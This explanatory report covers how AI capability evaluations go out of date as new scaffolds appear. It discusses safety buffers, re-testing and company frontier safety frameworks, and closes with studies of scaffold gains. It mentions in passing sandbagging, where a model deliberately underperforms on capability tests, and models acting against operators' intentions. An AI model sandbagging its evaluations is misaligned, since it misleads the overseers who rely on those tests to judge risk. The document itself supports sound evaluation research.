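# Fixed Capability Buffers and Repeated Re-testing of Released AI Models

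## What a capability test of an AI model shows, and why it can go out of date

A dangerous-capability test is a structured check of whether an AI model can help cause severe harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests before release, and a low score is one of their main reasons for calling a release safe. But the score only reflects how the model performed with the set-up used on the day of the test. After release, other people build new software around the model, which may let it succeed at tasks it failed in the test. A developer can prepare for this by releasing a model only if its score is some margin below the danger level, or by continuing to test it after release.

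### From a low score to a safety argument

The tests vary in cost and in how much they can establish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe would-be attackers need to cause serious harm but lack. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a long stretch of a simulated harmful project, some with the model and some without it, and the testers measure how much the model raised their success rate. For a model well behind the frontier, a relative assessment is usually enough, and it is cheap.

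A developer needs a capability threshold to turn a test result into a decision. This is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's long-term aim is to attach a set of tests to every threshold and decide beforehand which results count as crossing it.

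When a model scores below the threshold, the developer can make an inability argument, which is the argument that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. It is the simplest safety argument available, since it would hold even if every safeguard failed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an example from computer security:

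1. The developer picks a concrete danger. Here it is that the model might lift a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. It chooses proxy tasks, meaning exercises that are safe to run and that predict the real ability. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system.
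3. It estimates how non-experts and apprentices score on the exercises without the model, with only an internet search to help them.
4. It runs the model. If the score stays below the apprentices' level, the developer concludes that the model cannot supply the missing skill.

The developer starts with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model which cannot manage those will not manage harder ones.

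Every step can fail. The exercises may be poor predictors, or the estimate of human performance may be wrong. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure proves only that this attempt did not bring it out. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of the inability argument, which includes the claim that the systems will remain incapable of the proxy tasks even as they learn or are modified during deployment. A score from before release cannot establish this claim by itself.

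### Scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A scaffold is the software around a model that turns it into an agent: prompts, tools, memory, control loops and helper agents. Many engineers call this software a harness, as does Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026).

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug in a website's login page. In the basic setup, the model gets the question and whatever code the programmer pasted in, and writes a single reply. It cannot open the other files or run anything, so it cannot test its first guess and correct it if it is wrong.

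When the same model runs in a scaffold with a terminal, the scaffold sends it the request and a list of commands it may issue. The model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the work is finished. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which is about the company's own coding agent, describes this cycle as the core of every AI agent. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the steps an agent might take for a request like the login bug. The agent looks through the relevant files and runs the website's tests to find out which ones fail. It then changes the code, reruns the tests, fixes a minor style error that an automatic checker has flagged, and tests once more before returning the result. The scaffold can also save notes from earlier steps and add them to later prompts, which gives the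 model a memory it otherwise lacks.

The model itself is the same in both arrangements, but a wrong guess now produces an error message, which the model can read before it tries again. Some parts of a scaffold work around one model's particular weakness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so the engineers had the scaffold clear that text at intervals.

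A model and its scaffold are separate pieces of software, and people can recombine them. For example, the scaffold behind Codex's command-line version works with any model served through a compatible interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

### What the score belongs to

A tester has to choose some scaffold, even if it is just a bare prompt. The result therefore applies to an evaluated configuration, the exact combination of model, scaffold, tools and computing budget that the tester ran. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the score as $B(M,H)$, a function of the model $M$ and the harness $H$. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold.

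Researchers disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model, and they cite one model whose score differed by nearly 48 points between two scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a given model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and that only the largest of those gaps was clearly distinguishable from zero. However, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. This is relevant to safety too, because someone whose scaffold uses fewer tokens can make more attempts with the same number of tokens.

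Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models matched across scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark of web tasks to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the low figure is very uncertain (its interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577). How much of the work the scaffold does also matters. In the experiments of *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), models tied when the scaffold performed every critical step, but their scores differed when they had to do everything themselves.

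All of these comparisons measure the spread between scaffolds. An inability argument depends on how the model performs with the best scaffold anyone can find, since an attacker has no reason to use an average one. A large gap caused by a scaffold that suits the task badly is no cause for alarm if the developer tested with the better one.

The system people use after release can differ from the one the tester measured. A company that opens its model to outside programmers gives them $M$ and lets them supply $H$. Goemans and colleagues point out that an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent on the model, which might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model directly. If the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public, outsiders can also alter it, and nobody can recall it.

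### Three sources of error

The notation of Zhang and colleagues extends naturally to the passage of time. Let $H$ cover everything around the model, including tools and computing budget. Write $C(M,t)$ for the highest score that anyone could get from model $M$ with the methods available at time $t$. The developer tested model $M_0$ in set-up $H_0$ at time 0, and by time $t$ it may have changed the model to $M_t$. The distance between what people can now do with the model and what the test found is then

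$$
\begin{aligned}
C(M_t,t)-B(M_0,H_0) ={}& \underbrace{C(M_0,0)-B(M_0,H_0)}_{\text{under-elicitation}} \\
&+ \underbrace{C(M_0,t)-C(M_0,0)}_{\text{later scaffolds}} \\
&+ \underbrace{C(M_t,t)-C(M_0,t)}_{\text{changes to the model}}
\end{aligned}
$$

**Under-elicitation** is the gap between what a test showed and what the model could already have done with methods available at the time. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a test, through scaffolds, prompting, fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) or more computation per task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds techniques such as generating many answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise each other. Some gains require no new method, only more computation. AISI ran frontier models on seven benchmarks with different computing budgets,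 and success rates rose by up to 25 percent with larger budgets, as reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

Testers can shrink this gap by working harder. Goemans and colleagues want them to keep revising prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. They also allow for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, which more prompting might not fix. AISI wrote in its early lessons that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much capability as a well-motivated actor could. Testers who tune a scaffold on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government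 institutes, therefore tells evaluators in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to tune on one set of questions and report results on another.

**Later scaffolds** cause the error that the rest of this discussion mainly concerns. The error is zero on the day of the test and can only grow afterwards, provided that methods stay available once somebody has found them. Testers cannot measure it in advance because the scaffolds do not exist yet. The developer may not learn of it afterwards either. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards for new techniques but concede that some actors have reasons to keep their improvements to themselves. The error could be significant, since AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

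**Changes to the model.** Developers also update released models by training them further or lengthening the text they can take in. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that today's models do not learn from their users. Their parameters stay frozen until the developer ships an update, and the paper says an evaluation remains valid until then. But an evaluation can go out of date sooner because of what outsiders build around the model. Developers know when their own updates will ship, so they can run the tests again before each one. They could not do this for a model that learned continuously from users, though in January 2026 the Initiative judged that no frontier model yet did so at scale. Unlike growth in scaffolds, an update can also reduce a model's capabilities, for instance by removing a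 dangerous skill.

A gain in a model's score after release counts as under-elicitation if methods already public at release could have produced it, and as later improvement if it took newer methods. For example, a model might solve 20% of a set of tasks before release and 45% a year later, with its parameters unchanged. If it solves 30% with the best method that was public at release, the original tester missed 10 of the 25 percentage points and later work added the other 15. Telling the two apart requires rerunning the older methods. The distinction matters because more careful testing before release would have found only the first 10 points.

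### Two answers

One response is for the developer to keep a buffer between the model's tested capability and the capability threshold. If the threshold is $T$ and the buffer is $b$, the developer releases the model only when $B(M_0,H_0)+b \le T$. The inability argument then holds as long as the total gap in the equation above stays smaller than $b$. A buffer requires no work after release, but the developer has to guess $b$ in advance, and guessing too high holds back models that would have been harmless.

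The alternative to a buffer is re-evaluation, in which the developer or an outside body repeats the tests on the released model with current scaffolds. Either can also monitor the agents that other people build, and set triggers in advance, meaning events or measurements that oblige the developer to reassess the model. AISI's early lessons list the release of new agent frameworks among the reasons to test again. Re-evaluation relies on measurement rather than the forecasting a buffer requires, but it works only if someone notices in time and can still act. Goemans and colleagues illustrate the second condition with an openly published model. Once people have copied it, the developer cannot effectively take it offline, so the safety argument for such a model needs more foresight from the start.

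Policies usually combine a fixed buffer with repeated re-testing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a developer's written safety argument could contain. Its example includes an allowance for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and requires the developer to prepare a new argument once gains exceed that allowance. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must quantify a safety margin in the full risk assessment just before release and run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, including after release, according to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

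## How a fixed buffer is set before release

A developer that relies on a fixed buffer has to set the buffer's size before release. If the model comes too close to the danger level, the developer holds it back or adds stronger safeguards.

### The rule

The developer starts by choosing a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Testing for this directly would be slow and expensive. It would also give no warning, because a model that passed would already be over the threshold.

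The developer chooses an easier test, which a model should pass some time before it reaches the threshold. For the research threshold, Anthropic used software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that cannot do a wide range of these on its own can hardly replace a researcher, so Anthropic accepted failure on them as enough to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If a model passed, Anthropic would start testing for the threshold itself.

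Next the developer measures the model's capabilities, using as much elicitation as it can. Anthropic's testers used versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, assuming an attacker might either trick the model into answering or steal it and remove the refusals.

The developer then adds an allowance for what the test missed and for gains that will come later. It releases the model under its existing safeguards only if the total stays within the threshold:

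$$
B(M_0,H_0)+b \le T, \qquad b=\hat u+\hat s+\hat m
$$

As before, $B(M_0,H_0)$ is the tested score, $T$ is the threshold and $b$ is the buffer. The buffer combines the developer's estimates of the three errors described earlier: $\hat u$ for under-elicitation, $\hat s$ for later scaffolds and $\hat m$ for the developer's own changes to the model. Subtracting the buffer from the threshold gives the warning level, $A=T-b$, the highest score at which the developer may still release.

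Suppose experts judge that a model able to solve 60% of a set of hacking exercises would seriously help an attacker. The developer allows 5 points for under-elicitation, 15 for later scaffolds, and none for updates, because it will repeat the test before each one. The buffer is then 20 points, which puts the warning level at 40%. The developer can release a model that scores 35% but not one that scores 45%, even though 45% is still 15 points below the 60% threshold. If somebody later builds a scaffold that raises the released model's score by 30 points, to 65%, the buffer was too small.

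In this example the warning level and the threshold are scores on the same test. Developers more often use an easier test for the warning, as Anthropic did with its software tasks. That is practical, but one score cannot then be subtracted from the other, so developers must judge how large the buffer is.

### The units of a buffer

Companies have expressed buffers and testing intervals in effective compute, in calendar time and in test scores.

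Effective compute expresses a capability gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. A developer knows from its earlier models roughly how performance rises with training computation. If a new model performs as well as the old training method would have with four times the computation, its effective compute is four times higher. This holds even if the developer only doubled the actual computation and got the rest from better algorithms. Gains in this unit multiply, so a sixfold buffer means that

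$$
6E_0 \le E_T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log E_0+\log 6 \le \log E_T,
$$

where $E_0$ is the model's effective compute and $E_T$ is the level at which a model would reach the threshold. The second form is the release rule again, on a logarithmic scale.

This unit works well for planning tests during training, since the developer controls how much computation it adds. It works badly for scaffolds, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage of training, before anyone outside the company has built anything around the model. Anthropic also planned to average over many datasets in areas such as coding and science, and an average can hide a jump in one dangerous skill. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows $E_T$. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it was unclear how much larger a model would have to be to present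 a significant risk of catastrophe.

Setting the buffer in calendar time is much simpler. The developer assumes that outsiders improve their methods at a fairly steady pace and sets a number of months after which a test result expires. Anyone can check the date. But six months might bring a major new scaffold or nothing important, and the expiry date doesn't adjust for the difference.

The developer needs a rate of progress to compare months with a distance in effective compute. In a footnote about the general pace of AI progress, Anthropic informally estimates that post-training enhancements, improvements made after the main training run, add the equivalent of a threefold increase in training computation per year. At that rate, six months of enhancements would equal about a 1.7-fold increase, and a sixfold buffer would last about 20 months. Anthropic did not use the estimate to set a buffer,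 and an average rate is a poor guide to the largest gain that one new scaffold could bring.

A test score is the unit closest to the danger. Testers can measure the gain from a new scaffold directly by rerunning the test with it. However, a point does not always represent the same amount of progress. Going from 40% to 50% may take only a better prompt if the next tasks are easy, or a real advance if they are hard. When many tasks share one obstacle, a single new tool can solve them all at once. To convert points into months, the developer also needs a record of how earlier scaffolds changed the score.

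### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2023, used all of these units. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

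The stated purpose of the policy's numerical buffer was to stop a model from overshooting the danger threshold during training, since a model could pass it between tests. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute that would be dangerous. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the warning in one test and has almost four times the effective compute by the next. This leaves a factor of $6/4=1.5$ before the threshold, which was meant to let training continue while staff ran the tests.

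Anthropic relied mainly on two other provisions to account for gains after training. It promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also counted a model as ASL-3 if the model could reach the dangerous capabilities with further post-training work costing less than 1% of the model's training cost. Testers had to assume the best techniques known at the time, including scaffolds. This allowance covers under-elicitation, but not methods not yet invented. A cost limit would protect poorly against those, since a good scaffold can be cheap to write.

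Anthropic expressed the buffer as a score on its autonomy test. The model would attempt tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, with a budget of about $1,000 per attempt. One example task was to retrain a small open language model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that somebody could easily improve a 10% success rate. The warning threshold was passing half the tasks. Anthropic said this 50% threshold implemented the buffer, but the policy contains no calculation that connects 50% with a factor of six.

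The buffer also had a role after release. If a released model was later found to be able to pass the tests, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that, in most cases, the buffer would make withdrawing the model unnecessary. But training might already have used up part of the buffer. If only the factor of 1.5 remained, enhancements that added a factor of three per year would use it up in less than five months. Anthropic seems to have recognized that the pace of such gains mattered, since it wrote that higher safety levels might need a more conservative buffer to account for it.

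Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after about a year. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has no numerical buffer and lengthens the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that testing every three months had pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and that the science of evaluations was too immature to say with confidence how large the buffer should be. Versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) changed some thresholds and security rules but kept the new testing procedure.

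Under version 2.2, the staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a full assessment. It was if either of these conditions held:

- its performance on automated tests in risky areas corresponded to at least four times the effective compute;
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better scaffolds, had accumulated.

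The second condition could also apply to existing models. Anthropic said it counted in months because it did not yet have a metric for the effect of these improvements. The number of months therefore determined when the company would test again, but did not measure how much capability the new methods had added.

In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A footnote defines "widely accessible" methods as those available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. $\hat s$ therefore has to cover the progress that the company expects in widely accessible methods, but not surprising advances or techniques that are expensive or secret. Leaving out expensive and secret techniques makes some sense when the threshold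 concerns weapons made by people with basic technical training, although a secret technique becomes widely accessible once somebody publishes it.

According to the same footnote, Anthropic included "headroom" in case someone fine-tuned the model through the company's own service, or stole it, in the months after the test and used it to build a model above the threshold. Anthropic described these effects as very difficult to estimate. Its staff also had to forecast informally how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks in the next round of testing. Anthropic said it aimed to improve these forecasts until they could support judgements about risk, which implies that they could not yet do so in 2025.

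Dropping the factor of six was defensible, since Anthropic had no good way to derive it, but the new rule is harder for outsiders to check. Under the old rule, they could ask whether a model had passed half the tasks, but "sufficiently far" from a threshold has no fixed meaning. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement and shared it with the board and an external trust before release. Version 2.2 set no threshold for cyberattacks, so this rule did not apply to them, and Anthropic promised only to run tests before or after release. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reorganised the policy around published Risk Reports.

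### Claude Opus 4

If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, version 2.2 required it to act as though the model had crossed that threshold, even without proof that the model was dangerous. The company foresaw that there might be a long period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. Until then, all its models had been under ASL-2.

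The stricter level required Anthropic to bring in testers to attack the finished system and show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. Anthropic also had to watch for misuse, quickly fix any weakness that users found, and protect the model's parameters from theft by criminal groups, terrorists and most other non-state attackers. It expected the security work alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

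Anthropic also had to check Opus 4 against the next threshold up, which concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The buffer rule therefore still applied, with a higher $T$. For the lower threshold, the safety argument now depended on the safeguards. A new scaffold that makes the model more useful to a novice attacker does not by itself defeat this argument, as long as the safeguards still block the attacker's requests.

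Developers of open-weight models can hardly use this fallback. Anthropic noted that a model might be unable to withstand the required attacks once its parameters are public, because outsiders can probably remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The safety of such a model therefore depends almost entirely on the buffer.

If the safeguards were not ready, version 2.2 also let Anthropic use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or substituting a weaker model in the risky subject. If these were not enough, it had to withdraw the model until it could meet the standard. Anthropic did not need this part of the policy for Opus 4 because it could turn on the ASL-3 safeguards at launch. It did accept real drawbacks because it lacked proof of a margin, although the company itself decided how much proof was enough.

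### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds its buffer into the alert thresholds of its tests. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "early warning evaluations" for the company's capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, the warning level $A$ from the rule above, which has to be low enough to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the company runs the tests again.

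The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, called for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 2.0, published within a year, replaced these intervals with a statement that the company intends to test its most powerful models "regularly". Anthropic similarly dropped its buffer.

The newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* web page is 3.1, from April 2026. Under this version, the company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version of the model again only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the original case for release. An outsider's new scaffold does not change the version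 of the model, so it would not trigger this check. The company says it also manages risks after release, and draws on outside evaluations and its own monitoring where appropriate.

Google DeepMind tries to anticipate later scaffolds in the test instead of adding a separate allowance for them. Its testers try to give the model scaffolds, computing power and other aids like those in the systems people will probably build with it. In the rule's notation, the company chooses $H_0$ to resemble a future set-up, so that $\hat s$ can be smaller. This can work for scaffolds that the company can foresee and build itself, but not for scaffolds that nobody has thought of yet.

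Google DeepMind reasonably argues for caution because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research. It does not expect anyone to work significantly harder on that than it does, so it may judge this ability partly by how much a model accelerates the company's own research. The exception depends on that expectation, which a rival laboratory with better scaffolds would undermine.

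In both versions, Google DeepMind states in almost the same words that it may run its early warning tests more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. But it doesn't specify the size of the buffer or the rate of progress that would oblige it to act.

An alert threshold can also move up. Under version 3.1, if a model sets off an alert but Google DeepMind judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the company may update the threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate". Under version 2.0, it spoke of adding further assessments in that situation. Making the correction after seeing the model's result, with a product waiting, is a problem, even though it is reasonable to correct an alarm that goes off much too early. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed something similar during training, but only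 after Anthropic had written new tests and its board had approved a revised policy.

Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, and the danger that a model acts against its operators' intentions. Google DeepMind uses early warning tests to judge how close a model is to the tracked levels, but it defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels.

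### How the company frameworks compare

The buffer rule needs a capability threshold and full elicitation, and many companies' policies lack one or both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit AI safety organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve developers and finds capability thresholds in nine and a commitment to full elicitation in seven. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no thresholds by METR's count, so they have no $T$ from which to subtract a buffer. Magic and xAI have thresholds but no commitment on elicitation, so their models could appear to be well below the threshold only because the testers did not try hard to draw out their capabilities.

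In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a much more detailed assessment of twelve frameworks. They graded each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For every criterion, they gave a score, quoted the supporting passages and suggested improvements. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

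In the standard behind these grades, Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may arise unexpectedly, including through improvements after training. They also expect companies to keep checking that their safeguards work, since better scaffolding can make new ones necessary even if the model's own capabilities stay the same.

The criteria fall into four groups, two of which bear most directly on buffers. "Risk analysis and evaluation" covers how companies set thresholds. The median score in this group was 17%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would get only 39%, the lowest such figure in any group. "Risk treatment" includes monitoring results against thresholds set in advance. Its median was 21%, and the best combination would get 54%. Each group contains many criteria, so these scores cover more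 than the buffer.

A more specific finding concerns risk tolerance, the largest risk that a company is willing to accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining it. This matters for the size of the buffer, because nobody can choose $b$ on principle without deciding how often it may fail. If $G$ is the total gap between what the test found and what people will be able to do with the model, a developer that accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong needs a buffer for which

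$$
P(G>b)\le\varepsilon .
$$

Solving this for $b$ takes more than an estimate of the likely gains. A buffer that only covers the median forecast of $G$ fails about half the time, and a company that has not chosen $\varepsilon$ can call almost any buffer sufficient.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. A company could keep a large margin without publishing it, but outsiders can only hold it to its published commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. Google DeepMind's promise that it "may" adjust its alert thresholds has the same weakness.

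## How much new scaffolds have added to models already released

A developer that sets a buffer has to estimate $\hat s$, the amount that later scaffolds will add to the model's score. Researchers have published many comparisons of scaffolds, but most of them measure something else. They run one model in two scaffolds at about the same time and report the difference. The buffer has to cover the gain on an unchanged model between its release and some later date. In the earlier notation, the two quantities are

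$$
\underbrace{B(M_0,H_1)-B(M_0,H_2)}_{\text{difference on one day}}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\underbrace{C(M_0,t)-C(M_0,0)}_{\text{gain after release}} .
$$

A tester using the weaker scaffold could have found the difference on a single day before release by testing harder, so it counts as under-elicitation, not as part of $\hat s$.

A large difference on one day shows that scaffolds matter for the task, but it doesn't show how fast scaffolds improve.

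### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put sizes on these gains. They reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The results came from different tests, so the scores were not comparable. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training computation to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

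1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with computation $C$, without the new technique.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same computation, with the technique.
3. Estimate the computation $C'$ that a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the technique.
4. Divide, so that the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that has the model explore several lines of action, estimate how promising each one is, and continue from the best. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 did with only a few worked examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had used about ten times as much computation to train GPT-4, so they put the gain from LATS at the equivalent of more than a tenfold increase in training computation. This is a lower bound because they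 knew only that GPT-4 still scored lower, not how much more computation would have closed the gap.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Any fine-tuning that a technique needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. One typical technique would therefore have used up most of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy. However, most of these figures compare using a technique with not using it. A careful tester would already be using the well-known techniques, so a buffer has to cover how much a new technique improves on its predecessor. The review includes a few such comparisons. In one, researchers improved a program that picks the best of many solutions to a maths problem by training it to check every step and not only the final answer. The score rose by about 8 points, which Davidson and colleagues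 converted to a gain of about 8.

The unit works poorly for agents because a model without a scaffold cannot run code or browse the web. For many agent tasks, no amount of training would let it match the model with a scaffold, so $C'$ does not exist. For two other scaffolds in the review, there were too few data to calculate a gain. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on the HotpotQA question set by drawing a line through the scores of two models, and called the result very uncertain. One of their estimates for a mathematics technique was 1.2 million. Where extra training computation barely improves a score, almost any technique that improves it will look enormous in this unit. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own, and people who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it did well.

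The review prompted attempts to forecast such gains. Eli and Joel published one, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, as groundwork for experiments and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

METR (2024) ran an experiment to help set the size of a safety margin. It assembled 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions. It then ran versions of GPT-4 in four scaffolds that roughly traced a year of METR's development work. In the simplest scaffold, the model could only reason and run commands. The most elaborate had many more tools, and a second model chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. METR had trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings.

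In the simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release solved 30%, so OpenAI's own training after the main run had a large effect. METR's better scaffolds raised the June 2023 version's score from 30% to 38%, but each figure has a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and the gain was not statistically significant. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

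Of the early results, this one most resembles a gain after release, because the model stayed the same while one group worked on the scaffold. But it covers only that group's ideas, and METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service. METR also chose some tasks because a similar agent could already do part of them, which probably exaggerates the differences.

### Differences between scaffolds on one day

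Later comparisons of scaffolds have found score differences from below zero to about 80 points. Many of them use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that a model has to fix. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) concluded that a good scaffold can raise performance by up to 20%. GPT-4o rose from 23% to 33.2% when testers replaced one public scaffold with another, and Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% in a custom scaffold. Epoch AI measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528, while DeepSeek reported 57.6%, though the testers differed as well as the scaffolds. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to operate the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold, which ended the attempt whether or not the model could have fixed the bug.

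The differences are generally smaller for stronger models. On the same test, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and describes scaffolds as affecting weaker models most. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* provides a cleaner comparison by running three sizes of GPT-5.4 in a plain command-line scaffold and then in OpenAI's Codex. The full model gained 4.2 points, the mini version 12.4 and the nano version 14.7. The full model's lead over the nano version fell from 13 points in the plain scaffold to less than 3 in Codex. A developer who tests only in a plain scaffold before release could therefore underestimate a small model by more than a large one.

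METR found no such advantage for commercial scaffolds when it measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 outperformed METR's default scaffolds. A tester that already has a good general scaffold may therefore gain little from switching to a well-known one, at least on tasks like METR's.

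Opus 4.5 gained much more on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The test is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a team at Princeton. In December 2025, the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model scored 42% in the leaderboard's own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% with the same switch, but Claude Opus 4.1 fell by almost 10 points. The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or the older scaffold's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, a developer that uses the same scaffold for every model to compare them fairly may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

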